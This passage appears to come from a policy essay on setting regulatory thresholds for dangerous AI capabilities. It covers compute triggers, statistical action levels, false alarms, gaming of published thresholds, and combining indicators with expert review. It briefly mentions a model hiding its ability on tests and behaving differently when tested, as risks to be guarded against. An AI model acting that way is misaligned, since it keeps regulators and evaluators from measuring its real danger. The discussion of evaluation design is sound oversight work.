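Companies need to know in advance what the law requires, and a fixed number makes that easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute as a trigger partly because it is objective, but they suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, since it has to change as training becomes more efficient. An action level that changes is less predictable, though developers would know its value until the next review and could check the calculation. The need for predictability is still a good reason to keep compute as the trigger, and give notice of changes, for duties that begin before training, when there is no model to test. It is a weaker reason for release decisions, when the developer can test the model.

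Another objection is that wide margins will stop harmless systems. In the example, a model with a true success rate of 12% would score about 8.9% on average with the grader, and an action level of 6.3% would stop it about 90% of the time. With the largest samples in the table and quarterly reviews, the action level rises to 10.2%, and the same model would trigger the rule about 10% of the time. Developers who find the margin too strict can therefore narrow it by collecting better evidence.

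The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what the action level triggers. Suppose the first step is an expert review, and experts find 24 successes in 200 attempts. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is then about 16%, which is within the limit, so the false alarm has led only to one review. If the interval includes the limit, Raman and colleagues recommend collecting a larger sample. The rule should fix the size of that sample in advance, so that the developer can't keep adding attempts until the result is favourable.

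Some targets can't be measured safely or in time. Nobody can test how often a model would help cause a real epidemic, and even the laboratory trial with harmless materials took more than a year. The formula then needs another term for the gap between the harmless task and the real danger, and developers can't estimate that term from a labelled sample. They could follow the nuclear standard by using a bounding value and publishing their reasons, which fits Raman and colleagues' advice to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. But if experts can't defend any particular bound, the developer should present the limit as a judgement instead of giving a precise but uncalibrated number.

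Finally, a published action level may become a target. A developer could adjust a model until the grader's result was 5.9%, without making the model any less dangerous. The level and the method should still be public, because it would be unfair to hold companies to a secret level. The tasks should be private and new for each test, and every run should count, including those the developer would prefer to discard. These measures make it harder to tune a model to the test, but reviewers still need records of real use in case the model behaves differently when tested.

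### One threshold, several indicators or expert judgement

A single threshold is the easiest rule to apply and audit, but it depends entirely on one proxy. Raman and colleagues recommend using several criteria together when no single measure is reliable enough. Suppose each of three indicators misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and raises a false alarm for a safe one 5% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one of them can trigger action, the developer misses 2.7% of dangerous models but gets false alarms for 14% of safe ones.

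As with panels of judges, using several indicators doesn't help if they share a flaw, for example if all three are test scores and the model hides its ability. They are less likely to fail for the same reason if one is a test score, one is an attempt by outside experts to draw out the dangerous ability, and one is a sample of real use. A similar comparison, between the power outputs of identical plants, revealed Exelon's error.

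Expert judgement can account for dangers that nobody thought to measure, but companies can't easily predict it and outsiders can't easily check it. Experts can also forecast outcomes wrongly, as the virologists did for the laboratory trial. Raman and colleagues suggest that a threshold should be specific enough for evaluators with the same resources to agree whether a model has crossed it. A regulator could test this by giving two groups the same evidence and comparing their decisions and written reasons.

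The three approaches work best at different stages. A single threshold can force a review by a fixed date, several indicators can give the reviewers evidence that the proxy doesn't capture, and experts can then decide what to do. The experts should be free to impose stricter conditions immediately, but should relax them only after a new measurement of the target quantity.
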